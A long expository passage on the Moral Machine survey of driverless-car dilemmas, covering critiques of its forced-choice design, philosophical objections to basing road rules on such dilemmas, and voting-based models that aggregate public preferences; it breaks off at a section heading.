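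The argument is sound but limited. Visitors do seem to have used other tie-breaks in gender dilemmas. When Bigman and Gray's participants could choose only by sex, 87.7% saved the women. In the Moral Machine, where crossing signals, passengers and the car's course also varied, visitors saved the women in only about 56% of gender dilemmas, an AMCE of 0.12. But a visitor who wanted to ignore age had to think of a different rule unprompted and follow it for thirteen rounds. The simplest rule would have been to let the car stay on course every time, which few visitors did.

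Awad and colleagues also objected to the wording. Both of the unequal answers use the word "kill" but "treat equally" does not, which makes the third answer sound harmless. They suggest that an equally accurate version would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They place Bigman and Gray's reworded answer between these two extremes, and note that it reduced the equal-treatment share by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

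The share fell from 77.3% to 61.1% on age, from 39.7% to 17.9% on number, and only from 97.9% to 92.6% on gender. Some of this may be due to the participants, because Bigman and Gray switched from representative samples to Mechanical Turk when they changed the wording. But the drop for number suggests that the phrase itself attracted participants, since two-fifths of them chose it in the first survey even though it is not obvious what treating many people and few people "equally" would involve. The objection therefore weakens the case for a majority in favor of ignoring age, which harsher wording might well overturn, but barely affects the majority for ignoring gender.

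The most substantial part of the reply is a set of answers the team had not published before. After the thirteenth dilemma, visitors who agreed to help the researchers understand their decisions saw the page with nine sliders. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and anyone who wanted equal treatment could put it in the middle. More than 99% of the people who saw the page moved at least one slider, 585,531 in all.

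For four factors, visitors most often set the slider away from the middle, wanting cars to favour humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For four others (women, fitness, pedestrians and staying on course) they most often chose the middle, and the dilemmas had already shown weak preferences on these. The two sets of answers clearly conflicted only on status, where visitors had favoured executives over the homeless quite strongly in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment on the slider. Awad and colleagues think the dilemmas may have exposed an implicit bias, and that the same visitors would probably be unhappy to see a car act on it.

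These sliders are a less independent check than they appear, because the site set each one's starting position to a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the answers they had just given. Somebody who had saved the younger group both times would have found the age slider already set towards the baby, so the forced choice influenced the measure that was supposed to test it. Starting values tend to pull people's final answers towards them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair add that people may not want to contradict decisions they have just made.

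The team separately plotted the sliders that people had moved and found the same pattern. This doesn't rule out anchoring, because a visitor who drags a slider only part of the way back to the middle may still be anchored to its starting position. The number of people who moved a given slider ranged from 190,862 to 581,496, so two-thirds of users left the least-used one where the site had put it. The middle of the scale also had no label, so a slider set there could mean "treat them equally" or "no opinion".

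Anchoring matters most where the sliders agree with the dilemmas. The result for status is fairly convincing, because people had to move the slider away from their own record to reach the middle. The result for age is not, because a firm preference for the young would look the same as a reluctance to move the slider. The two camps disagree mainly about age, and on the other factors they are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both found support for equal treatment on gender, fitness and status. Both also found that most people want to save the larger group and, once Bigman and Gray had reworded the third answer, that people lean towards saving the law-abiding.

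### Choosing an act and choosing a rule

The two teams also asked different questions. Moral Machine visitors decided what one car should do to one set of people, while Bigman and Gray's participants decided how to program self-driving cars in general. *Machine Morality* (2020), an article in the University of North Carolina magazine *Endeavors*, describes this as the difference between the experiments: the MIT researchers gave people scenarios and asked them to choose, while Bigman asked people directly for their preferences.

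Somebody could sensibly answer a question about one crash differently from a question about a general rule. A man of eighty might think that a driver who swerved towards him to miss a child had done the right thing, and still object to software that tells every car in the country to do so. Unlike the driver's choice, the software officially puts old people at extra risk on every journey. General questions about men and women or rich and poor also make it obvious that the subject is discrimination, so participants may give the answer that sounds respectable, as Awad and colleagues warn. A visitor to the Moral Machine, looking at two clusters of small figures, is less likely to notice that the choice involves discrimination.

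The distinction between judging single crashes and choosing rules cannot explain the difference between the two groups in Bigman and Gray's main survey, because both groups were choosing rules and differed only in whether they were offered a third answer. It may explain part of the gap between their figures and the Moral Machine's. Separating the two influences would require four randomly assigned groups, with half of the participants judging single crashes and half judging programs, and a third answer offered to half of each.

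One reason to prefer Bigman and Gray's question is that carmakers write rules. But judgments of single acts also matter, because the public will mostly learn about those rules from particular crashes. People who hear about a crash may also react to the rule behind it. De Freitas and Cikara found in 2021 that participants were more outraged by cars that deliberately killed members of a particular group than by cars that killed at random, even if the group was not one they favoured. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman summarised that finding in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) and went on to ask what people think equal treatment would involve.

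### What the car would do instead

A rule to treat people equally does not specify where a car should steer. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman prefer the word "impartiality" and follow the philosopher Bernard Gert in calling a choice impartial when certain considerations do not influence it. Impartiality rules out deciding by sex or age but leaves open how to decide. If a woman is in the car's path and a man is beside it, an impartial car could stay on course and kill the woman, draw lots, or alternate from one crash to the next. Drawing lots gives both people the same chance of surviving. Staying on course doesn't, but it is still impartial because the car would also have stayed on course if a man had been in its path.

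These rules can also lead to absurd results if a car follows them alone. In one of the paper's examples, a car is about to hit a mother and her child. It can swerve left and kill only the child, or swerve right and kill only the mother. Never swerving would kill both, and drawing lots among all three options might too. The sensible impartial rule is to save as many people as possible and then draw lots between the remaining options.

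In *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) explicitly offered participants a random draw. An empty self-driving car had to kill either one pedestrian on one side of the road or two on the other, and participants could choose a side or let chance decide with equal odds. Of 389 Americans who passed the attention checks, 67.6% had the car kill the one pedestrian and 30.6% chose the draw, even though it kills 1.5 people on average instead of one. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suspected that support for equality might disappear once people saw that it could mean randomising, but in this survey nearly a third of people supported it even with the odds stated.

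In a second scenario, neither option would help more people. An algorithm had to send the only available specialist to one of two hospital patients, a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85% chance. Of 372 participants, 51.1% preferred the draw. The Moral Machine's dilemmas about age, gender, fitness and status also had equal numbers on each side, but participants could not choose a draw.

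Bodenschatz and colleagues also ran the choice with real money in a German laboratory. Students earned €8.70 on average for a tedious task. One student in each group of four then chose whether one of the other three or the remaining two would lose their pay, or left it to a random draw. Of the 50 students who made this decision, 46% chose the draw, compared with 34.6% of 52 students in a version without consequences. With groups this small the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that people randomise less when the losses are real. They were not simply avoiding the decision either. When 72 other students awarded points for morality, half gave the most to the person who had used the draw, and 45.8% gave the most to the person who had taken the money from one student rather than two.

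Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman compared three impartial rules in a single survey of 102 participants in November 2023. Each participant answered nine questions about how to program self-driving cars. The questions paired a man with a woman, a doctor with a homeless person, and a child with an elderly person. The third answer was to stay on course, to draw lots, or to alternate. The example they print states the deaths in all three answers, which addresses the earlier complaint that the word "kill" was missing.

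Participants took the impartial answer 89.5% of the time for gender, 73.5% for status and only 41.2% for age. Most wanted the car to spare the child. This reverses the majority view in both of Bigman and Gray's surveys, and Bigman is an author of all three. The paper suggests that the framing may be responsible, since its participants chose between definite actions and never saw the word "equally". The sample is small, and answering nine similar questions may have led people to repeat their answers. Still, these participants were choosing a rule and had a third answer, so neither the forced choice nor the difference between acts and rules can explain why they favoured the young.

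Of the three impartial rules, they liked staying on course best, choosing it 76.1% of the time when it was offered, against 67.0% for drawing lots and 61.1% for alternating. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a review of surveys on self-driving cars, describes a similar result from another survey, whose participants wanted the car to keep to its lane and brake hard whether or not that led to the best outcome. But Moral Machine visitors kept the car on course in barely more than half of their dilemmas. Staying on course may appeal to people mainly as a fair way of not choosing, and the website presented it only as one of two outcomes, both with deaths.

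### How much of each effect the forced choice could have made

The later surveys allow a rough estimate of how much tie-breaks could have inflated the Moral Machine's results. Suppose that only people who reject equal treatment decide by age, that they always save the young, and that everyone else chooses at random. The AMCE then equals the first group's share of the population, which is the highest value that considered preferences alone could produce. If the published figure is higher, either tie-breaks made up the difference or the Moral Machine's visitors held different opinions from the survey respondents.

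The table compares these ceilings with the worldwide AMCEs as Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair list them.

| Visitors favoured | Ceiling, reworded survey of 2019 | Ceiling, survey of 2023 | Moral Machine AMCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people over fewer | 0.82 | not asked | 0.51 |
| Legal over illegal crossers | 0.53 | not asked | 0.35 |
| Young over old | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Higher over lower status | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
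| Fit over less fit | 0.11 | not asked | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Tie-breaks aren't needed to explain the preferences for saving more people and sparing the law-abiding. The effects for fitness and for women are slightly above their ceilings, by amounts that a difference between samples could explain. The effect for status exceeds its ceiling in both surveys, by 0.09 and 0.20, and status is also the only factor on which the slider answers contradicted the dilemma answers. The case that the forced choice created a preference is therefore strongest for status, where it rests on two kinds of evidence with different weaknesses.

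The published effect for age, 0.49, is above the ceiling from the 2019 wording and below the one from the 2023 wording. If the 2019 wording better captures what people want, tie-breaks account for at least a fifth of the effect, but if the 2023 wording does, they need not account for any of it. An effect below its ceiling may still include tie-breaks, because people who want cars to save the young will not always choose to save them when the signals, the passengers and the car's course favor the other choice.

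## The view that such dilemmas are the wrong basis for road rules

Many philosophers and engineers would object to basing car programs or traffic rules on the Moral Machine answers even if every visitor had answered sincerely, with a third option and plenty of time to think. Some argue that real cars never know for certain what a manoeuvre will do or whom it will hit. Others argue that the dilemmas are too rare to matter, or that nobody is entitled to choose victims in advance. These objections often appear together, but they are independent. For example, someone could believe that such crashes happen every week and still deny that a carmaker may decide who dies in them.

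Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) state their conclusion in the title of their letter to *Nature*, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez argue that arguments about such dilemmas are too contrived to be useful in practice, and that engineers and policymakers should ignore them.

### Cars that act on probabilities

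In 2016, a year after journalists and academics began comparing driverless cars with runaway trolleys, the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued that a verdict on the trolley can't simply be applied to the car. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) retells their argument. Anyone who considers a trolley case knows that diverting the trolley will save five people and kill one. People who program a car don't know what will happen in a crash or how bad it will be, so they have to work with estimates. Nyholm and Smids held that reasoning about risk is "categorically different from reasoning about known facts and certain outcomes".

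Taking probabilities into account can change which choice minimises deaths. In an invented example, a car can stay on course, with a 30% chance of killing the one pedestrian ahead, or swerve, with a 5% chance of killing each of three people on the pavement. In the Moral Machine's version, whichever group the car hits is certain to die, so staying on course minimises deaths. With the probabilities included, staying on course kills 0.3 people on average and swerving kills 0.15, so swerving minimises deaths.

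The car may also be wrong about who or what is there. In 2016 a man died when his Tesla, in "autopilot" mode, hit a white truck that its sensors had not properly distinguished from the bright sky. The crash does not show how well present sensors work, but it shows a kind of error that the Moral Machine left out, because its visitors could open a text that listed every character. A car that follows the rule "spare the younger group" needs software that estimates ages, and if the software mistakes the older group for the younger, the rule protects the wrong people. Social status would be even harder to judge, since people on the street show no reliable sign of being executives.

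Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, accepts that real crashes involve risk but denies that this makes the dilemmas irrelevant. He relies on the standard theory of decisions under risk. Say a car doesn't know whether a pedestrian will step into the road. There are two possible worlds, one in which she does and one in which she doesn't. The car has a degree of belief in each world, written *cr*, and a number for how good or bad each outcome is morally, called its utility and written *u*. The best-known rule then has the car choose the action with the highest expected utility:

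Expected utility of an action = Σ*i* *cr*(world *i*) × *u*(outcome of the action in world *i*)

In an example with invented numbers, a pedestrian has a 2% chance of stepping out in front of the car. If she does, the harm is 100 units if the car has kept its speed and 20 if it has slowed. Slowing always adds 1 unit of harm, for the delay and the chance that another driver hits the car from behind. The average harm is then 2 units for keeping speed (0.02 × 100) and 1.4 for slowing (1 + 0.02 × 20), so the car should slow down. If we judged the harm to the pedestrian to be half as bad, the averages would be 1 unit for keeping speed and 1.2 for slowing, and the car should keep its speed.

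The two calculations use the same probabilities and differ only in the value placed on the harm. Keeling argues that someone has to work out what the utilities should depend on (harm, fairness, responsibility, the difference between killing and letting die) before anyone can calculate risk. Dilemmas whose outcomes are known for certain are one way to do that.

This is a good answer to the claim that risk makes dilemmas useless, but a less convincing reason for taking values directly from them. The formula assumes that a 1% chance of killing somebody counts one hundredth as much as killing them. Many people would refuse to kill a bystander to save three others, yet would accept a manoeuvre that exposed the bystander to a slight risk for the same benefit. Scaling down their verdict on the certain case would give the wrong answer for the risky one.

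Keeling also defends a much narrower use of dilemmas than the Moral Machine's. He wants philosophers to compare cases to find out which features of an action matter. In one of his cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car can brake, in which case the crowd dies, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, which kills him and deflects the skid. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to hit the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks this demands too much, so something else must matter too, presumably whether the car does the harm or merely allows it.

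Keeling gives up the idea of turning verdicts on dilemmas into instructions for a crash. Such instructions assume that the car has information on how many people are at risk. They also need explicit rules, but the software that makes a car's decisions usually learns its behaviour from data and contains none. Keeling considers this objection decisive. He thinks conclusions from trolley cases should instead inform the engineers, philosophers and others who work together on a car's design.

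The philosopher Frances Kamm, who has written on the trolley problem for decades, objects to the comparison for a different reason. Nyholm reports her point that philosophers carefully designed trolley cases to find out when one may kill some people to save others, while many of the driverless-car cases are about something else. The Moral Machine's dilemmas on age, gender, fitness and status fit her description, because participants choose which people to save when the numbers on both sides are equal.

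### Who caused the danger

Nyholm and Smids saw another difference between trolley cases and real crashes in how responsibility is treated. Nyholm writes that when a teacher presents the footbridge case, some student usually asks whether the person who pushes the man would go to jail, and the teacher tells the student to set that aside. Nobody can set aside responsibility after a real crash. Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its cars collided with a bus in 2016. Tesla denied responsibility for the crash with the white truck. Uber offered a financial settlement to the family of Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian its experimental car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

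Kamm and another philosopher, Antti Kauppinen, argue that in traffic, a person who created the danger by reckless behaviour may fairly bear more of the risk. Trolley cases leave this out because everyone in them is equally innocent. The Moral Machine captured a little of it with its crossing signals. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* lists preferences for sparing people who behave lawfully and for saving more people among the few results that hold up across surveys in different settings.

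Even when a Moral Machine dilemma included a crossing signal, visitors learned little about how the crash came about. The car's brakes had failed in every dilemma, and they never learned why. If the owner was inside and had ignored a warning light for a month, many visitors would presumably have wanted the car to hit the barrier, but they might not have if the manufacturer had fitted a faulty part.

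Keeling replies that a case can leave out some morally relevant features without making the others irrelevant. That is right, but it doesn't settle how much each feature matters, which is what an average marginal component effect (AMCE) is supposed to measure. The weak preference for pedestrians over passengers in the Moral Machine data is an average over the circumstances the site showed, and it could grow or change direction in a survey that told respondents why the brakes failed.

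### How rare is too rare

Car and technology companies have mostly answered the trolley question by saying it won't come up. According to Nyholm, their representatives have also complained that the comparison stifles innovation. The *Washington Post* reported in 2016 that Google's head of self-driving cars was playing down the problem.

*Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?*, an essay on the blog Freewheeling, uses a simple calculation to argue against focusing on such dilemmas. On some estimates, people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a trolley case arose once every 12 billion miles, an assumed rate, there would be about 1,000 a year. If each case killed one person, these crashes would account for less than 0.1% of the more than one million road deaths each year. Engineers would save more lives by making ordinary crashes 0.1% rarer than by answering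 every dilemma perfectly, since even a perfect answer leaves somebody dead.

If driverless cars prevented 90% of road deaths, the estimate that Bonnefon and colleagues cited, the same 1,000 cases would make up a larger share of the remaining deaths, nearly 1%. The cars might also prevent some of the dilemmas, which would lower that share.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that such dilemmas may rarely occur, because they require both a crash that the car cannot avoid and enough control for the car to choose between victims. A slow car has time to choose, but its passengers would probably survive hitting a wall, so the choice would no longer be between one death and another. A car going fast enough to kill everyone concerned has little time left to steer. A fault that disables the brakes may well disable other systems too. Himmelreich offered this as a worry, since the answer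 depends on engineering facts. Rebecca Davnall has similarly argued that if a car is working normally and somebody appears within its braking distance, the safest response is always to brake hard without swerving. The Moral Machine excluded that response by having the brakes fail.

Some plausible cases survive these objections. Keeling describes a two-lane bridge on which a bus swerves into the path of a driverless car. Nothing in the car has failed, and it can either brake and hit the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. But the outcomes would be a range of likely injuries to different people, whereas in a Moral Machine dilemma exactly one of two groups will die.

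The defenders of dilemmas mostly say that it doesn't matter how often such crashes happen. Awad and colleagues want a rule in place however rare they are, and members of their team add that a single one could badly damage public trust, because the press covers crashes of driverless cars far more heavily than others. Keeling thinks it is a mistake in logic to reject the dilemmas for being unrealistic. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, but the law is still useful for predicting how real gases behave. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* likewise argues that critics who point to a lack of realism must also name a difference that stops a conclusion from carrying over to real cases.

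The comparison with gases works for Keeling's use of the cases but less well for the Moral Machine's. Physicists trust the gas law because they have measured how closely real gases follow it and where it fails. Nobody has similarly measured how well a choice between two drawings indicates what a car should do on a wet road. Risk and responsibility are also the kind of differences between the dilemmas and real driving that critics are supposed to name.

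### Whether anyone may choose the victim

The philosopher John Harris objects to the whole project, and in *The Immoral Machine* (2019) he calls the assumptions of Awad and colleagues about cars, morality and the law "breathtakingly reckless". Their argument, as he reads it, is to find out what the public prefers, claim popular acceptance on that basis, and persuade buyers and manufacturers that the cars are running the right program. Nyholm finds two main complaints in Harris's response. The first is that a society should settle matters of life and death through slow moral and legal deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoons. The second is that a car that targets some people in preference to others judges who should live, which Harris thinks no machine should be in a position to do.

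If Harris is right, most visitors' preference for saving the young would not make it permissible to put the old at greater risk, however large the majority.

The Moral Machine's team leaves the rules to policy experts, who might use citizens' preferences to break a tie when they cannot agree. This answers the objection that an online poll would set the rules, but not Harris's objection to machines that choose between people, because experts who adopted the public's preference for the young would also be building such a choice into the cars. A carmaker that favoured its passengers would be doing the same. At the Paris motor show in 2016, Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes told an interviewer that the company's driverless cars would always give priority to the people inside them, and *Business Insider* reported that Mercedes planned to let its cars kill pedestrians.

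Harris's position still allows a rule that the car always brakes in its own lane, which singles out nobody. Some people will die under that rule who would have lived under another. His objection is therefore strong against rules based on age or status, and most people in Bigman and Gray's surveys seem to agree with him there. It is harder to accept when braking in lane would kill five people and swerving would kill one.

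Allen Wood, another philosopher, objects to trolley cases in general. He approves of the novelist Dorothy Allison, who refused to say whether a single lifeboat should go to five people or to one, and asked why there were not more lifeboats. For the Moral Machine, the equivalent questions would be why the car had no back-up brakes and why it was driving so fast near a crossing. These are better questions for a regulator, who can act on them years ahead. But they don't help a captain who already has too few lifeboats, and somebody will still write the software for a car whose back-up brakes also fail.

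Himmelreich objects that a dilemma asks one person what is right, while people who disagree deeply about morality have to live under the same traffic rules. They need a compromise that most of them can accept, which he considers a political problem. Keeling agrees that the rules need broad acceptance but denies that this is enough, because a society could agree on immoral rules. He adds that the public broadly accepts laws against theft and murder, even though the strongest arguments for them are partly moral. Both positions give public opinion a role without letting it decide the rules alone.

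### Dividing small risks between road users

A car that never meets a dilemma still affects who gets hurt. The Moral Machine's team has made this argument with a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. Giving either one more room leaves less for the other and shifts a little risk between the cyclist and the people in the car. Although no single trip involves choosing a victim, where the car drives in the lane amounts to such a choice over millions of trips.

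The table illustrates this with invented probabilities. A car with one passenger overtakes a cyclist as a truck comes the other way, and the car can take one of three positions in its lane. The figures are deaths per ten million such manoeuvres.

| Position in the lane | Cyclist | Passenger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Middle of the lane | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Close to the truck | 4 | 4 | 8 |

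When overtaking the cyclist, a car that put its passenger first would drive close to the cyclist, while one that minimised deaths would keep to the middle of the lane. The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed a third rule for crashes, under which a car picks the action that gives whoever is worst off the best chance of survival. This rule would send the car close to the truck, where nobody's risk exceeds four in ten million. Over a billion manoeuvres, driving there instead of in the middle would kill 200 more passengers and 100 fewer cyclists.

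Engineers therefore can't avoid the trade-off between groups by braking. Unlike in the dilemmas, though, the car doesn't need to know anyone's age or income, and everyone at risk is very likely to get home. The Moral Machine also doesn't show how much extra risk to passengers the public would accept to reduce the risk to cyclists by a given amount. Visitors slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers, but they were choosing between certain deaths, and none of the scenarios included a cyclist.

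The team accepts that its data cannot solve this statistical version of the problem, and offers them as a starting point. In its example, conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program would reduce this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both save 80 lives, so a preference for saving more people doesn't favor either. The first cuts deaths by 81% among passengers and 75% among cyclists, while the second cuts them by 99% and 5%. People who think cyclists should share in the technology's benefits will choose the first, while those who think a car's safety should go to the people who paid for it may choose the second.

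A careful driver slows down more for a child at the kerb than for an adult, because the child is more likely to run out. A car could do the same based on that probability, without any rule about whose life is worth more.

### Testing everyday driving

Some critics of the dilemmas want to discuss ordinary driving instead. In an article for general readers, Himmelreich calls extreme situations a distraction and says that the hard questions arise at crosswalks and in the design of traffic systems. Deciding how much a car should slow down at a crossing when somebody might step out means balancing safety against the time of everybody on the road. Human drivers each choose that balance for themselves, while a fleet running the same software applies one balance across a whole city.

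Researchers who use dilemmas have come to similar conclusions. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* acknowledges that such scenarios greatly exaggerate the moral decisions cars will face. It recommends studying how aggressively a car may drive in heavy traffic, or whether it may speed for a passenger with a serious medical condition. In a press release distributed by AlphaGalileo, Veljko Dubljević of North Carolina State University says that accidents often stem from low-stakes decisions, such as driving five miles an hour over the limit. His team has tested a method that surveys people's moral judgments about these decisions instead of dilemmas. The participants in the test were philosophers, and the team hopes to use data collected this way to train driverless cars.

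Passing a driving test shows little about how someone drives, and we presume that common sense will guide them in situations the test didn't cover. In *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021) argue that driverless cars probably shouldn't get the same presumption, and that testers should check them for common sense directly instead of relying on dilemmas. According to the trade publication Inside Autonomous Vehicles, they look for cars that are safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable under real conditions.

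Such tests suit the driverless cars now carrying passengers in some American cities much better than a questionnaire about executives and the homeless does. They also avoid Harris's objection, because a car can pass them all without ranking anybody. But the six qualities can conflict. A car that leaves its lane to avoid a child may be safer on that occasion but is less predictable. Testers also need a definite meaning for "reasonable". An examiner deciding whether a car passed a cyclist too closely needs to know how much extra risk to the passenger would have been reasonable.

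## The view that a machine can learn the judgments and vote with them

Someone has to decide what is reasonable before testers can judge a car's driving or programmers can settle a dilemma. Several computer scientists and psychologists, including members of the Moral Machine team, proposed using a statistical model to get the answer from the public. A program would estimate each visitor's judgments from the data, combine the estimates, and use the result to decide cases that no visitor had seen.

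A real crash would match none of the site's dilemmas exactly, so a car couldn't use the answers directly as instructions. It could use the data only if something in the answers carries over from one case to another.

### From characters to a predicted choice

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) builds on a theory from cognitive science that people learn abstract moral principles from those around them, then choose the outcome that scores highest on those principles.

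Their program counts who survives in each outcome of a dilemma, for example two elderly men and a girl. It translates these characters into abstract features. A female doctor counts once as female and once as a doctor, and elderly men and elderly women both count as old. This reduces 24 entries to 18 features, so an answer about an elderly man is also evidence about elderly women.

Each visitor has a weight *w* for every feature, and the value of an outcome, called its utility, is the weighted sum of its features *f*:

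*u*(outcome) = Σ*k* *w**k* × *f**k*

A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, then turns the difference between the two utilities into the probability that the visitor makes the car swerve:

Pr(swerve) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−[*u*(swerve) − *u*(stay)])

For example, suppose swerving would save a girl and staying on course would save an elderly man and woman. A hypothetical visitor gives each person a weight of 1, adds 0.6 for being young and 0.2 for being female, and subtracts 0.3 for being old. The girl scores 1.8 and the couple 1.6, and the curve turns that difference of 0.2 into a 55% chance that the visitor swerves. If the visitor subtracted 0.6 for old age instead, the couple would score 1.0 and the chance of swerving would rise to 69%. Equal utilities give 50%. Under the model, people are therefore inconsistent, especially when the two outcomes have similar utilities.

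One session supplies thirteen answers, too few to estimate eighteen weights reliably. Kim and colleagues therefore treated each visitor as a member of a group, such as a country. They assumed that members' weights follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution around the group's average, and estimated the group's and members' weights together. If a visitor's answers contain little information about doctors, that visitor's estimated weight for doctors stays close to the group's average. The model also uses connections between features, so if people who value babies highly tend to value pregnant women highly, an answer about a baby also shifts the estimate for pregnancy. From 1,287 answers by 99 Danish visitors, the method estimated one set of weights for the group and one for each member.

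### Predicting the last five answers

Such a model is judged by its held-out accuracy, the share of judgments outside its training data that it predicts correctly. Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 visitors who had finished at least one session and kept the first thirteen answers of each, 130,000 in all. They trained the model on each visitor's first eight answers and tested it on the other five. They ran this test on samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 visitors, treating each sample as one group.

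They compared the model with three simpler ones. The first used the same weights for everybody, one for each of the twenty characters and the other circumstances. The second also used the same weights for everybody, but for the abstract features. The third gave each visitor separate weights and ignored the group. With larger samples, accuracy improved for the full model and for both models with shared weights. It stayed flat for the model that ignored the group, because that model can't use one visitor's answers to predict another's.

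Kim and colleagues attribute the full model's higher accuracy to modelling individuals and using group data to inform the estimates for each person. They report accuracy as curves on a chart and give no percentages, so the test is better evidence for how the models rank than for how predictable people are. The test also covers a narrow task, predicting a person's later quiz answers from their earlier ones. The researchers suggest testing whether the weights carry over to other kinds of dilemma.

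Kim and colleagues also looked at how long 1,727 American visitors took to make 22,451 judgments, leaving out any that took more than two minutes. Visitors answered faster when the model predicted their choice with near certainty and slower when it put the odds near 50%. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents how people resolve dilemmas. But someone working down a short list of rules would show the same pattern, answering quickly when the first rule settles the matter and slowly when it doesn't. Researchers have since used neural networks to look for what a weighted sum misses.

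### A summary of 1.3 million voters

A car that can predict each visitor's answer still needs a way to choose when the answers conflict. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) had already built one in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, using 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 visitors. Their system fits a model to each visitor and combines the models into one. When a car meets a new dilemma, the system uses the combined model to hold an election among the available outcomes on the visitors' behalf.

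Each voter's model has 23 weights. Twenty are for the number of characters of each type, and the other three are for the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. As in the other model, an outcome's average utility is a weighted sum. The actual utility varies around that average from one judgment to the next, so a voter sometimes picks the outcome with the lower average. The program looks for the weights that make the voter's recorded answers most probable.

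An emergency leaves no time to run 1.3 million models, so the system averages all the voters' weights in advance. The car then picks the outcome with the highest weighted sum under the averaged weights. The main theorem of Noothigattu and colleagues explains why they call this an election, though it hardly looks like one.

The theorem relies on a condition called swap-dominance. Option *a* swap-dominates option *b* if every ranking that places *a* above *b* has at least as much support as the same ranking with *a* and *b* exchanged. An invented electorate with three options meets the condition:

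| Ranking with *a* above *b* | Voters | With *a* and *b* exchanged | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 30% | *b*, *a*, *c* | 20% |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 20% | *b*, *c*, *a* | 12% |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 10% | *c*, *b*, *a* | 8% |

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a voting rule can't elect *b* here without also electing *a* if it treats all voters alike and all options alike, and if moving up in somebody's ranking never hurts an option. Most familiar rules qualify, including plurality (most first places wins) and the Borda count, which gives points for each position. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that when a single averaged model generates the rankings, the option with the highest average utility swap-dominates all the others. All these rules then elect that option, possibly in a tie, so there is no need to argue about which rule to use.

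The system also has a property they call stability, which means that removing an option the system would not have chosen does not change its choice. Elections can lack this property. In one of their examples, half of the voters rank five options *x*, *u*, *v*, *y*, *w*, and the other half rank them *y*, *w*, *x*, *u*, *v*. The Borda count elects *x*, but if *u* and *v* become impossible, it elects *y*. A car that behaved like this would change whom it hits when options it would not have chosen became impossible.

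The theorem applies to the averaged model's rankings, which may differ from those of the 1.3 million voters. The important decision is therefore to average the weights. To measure the effect of averaging, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choice with a Borda count over rankings drawn from the individual models. In 3,000 test cases, the two choices matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

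These figures measure how well the summary matches the individual models. The team could not check how well those models match the people, because nobody knows what the visitors would have elected. In simulations with known preferences, the models of twenty voters picked the right winner among five options 84.3% of the time when each voter had made 30 comparisons, and 92.4% of the time with 100. Moral Machine visitors made about fourteen each. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too few and suggest the group-based method of Kim and colleagues as a remedy.

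### Three voters and one dilemma

Averaging voters' weights and counting their votes can give opposite results. For example, a car might either stay on course and spare an elderly couple, or swerve and spare one girl. Three hypothetical voters each give every person a weight of 1, plus some extra weight for a child.

| Voter | Extra weight for a child | Score for the couple | Score for the girl | Would spare |
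|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | the couple |
| Boris | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | the couple |
| Clara | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | the girl |
| Average of the three | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | the girl |

The car spares the couple by a majority vote of two to one. If the weights are averaged instead, it spares the girl, because Clara leans heavily towards her while Anna and Boris lean only slightly towards the couple.

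The test that gave 98.2% drew random answers from each voter's model instead of counting each voter's preferred choice once, so it would not have detected this disagreement. Under the formula of Noothigattu and colleagues, Anna would spare the couple 58% of the time, Boris 62% and Clara 2%. That averages to 41%, so the girl wins this vote too. The high agreement therefore shows that averaging weights closely matches a vote in which voters with weaker preferences count for less. Averaging might agree less often with a strict majority vote.

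The program can't observe feelings, so it is hard to defend averaging by saying that strong feelings should count for more. The program infers a large weight when a voter's answers follow a feature very consistently, and Clara may have applied the rule "save the child" without caring more than Anna does. Fourteen answers also can't determine 23 weights. Some set of weights will often reproduce every answer a voter gave, and doubling all of them makes those answers more probable under the model. The size of the weights then depends partly on the fitting procedure.

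None of the 23 weights covers whether the car stays on course or swerves. If a visitor follows the rule "never swerve", the program can therefore only treat the answers as judgments about the people on the road, and its summary cannot represent the rule.

### The case for letting the models decide

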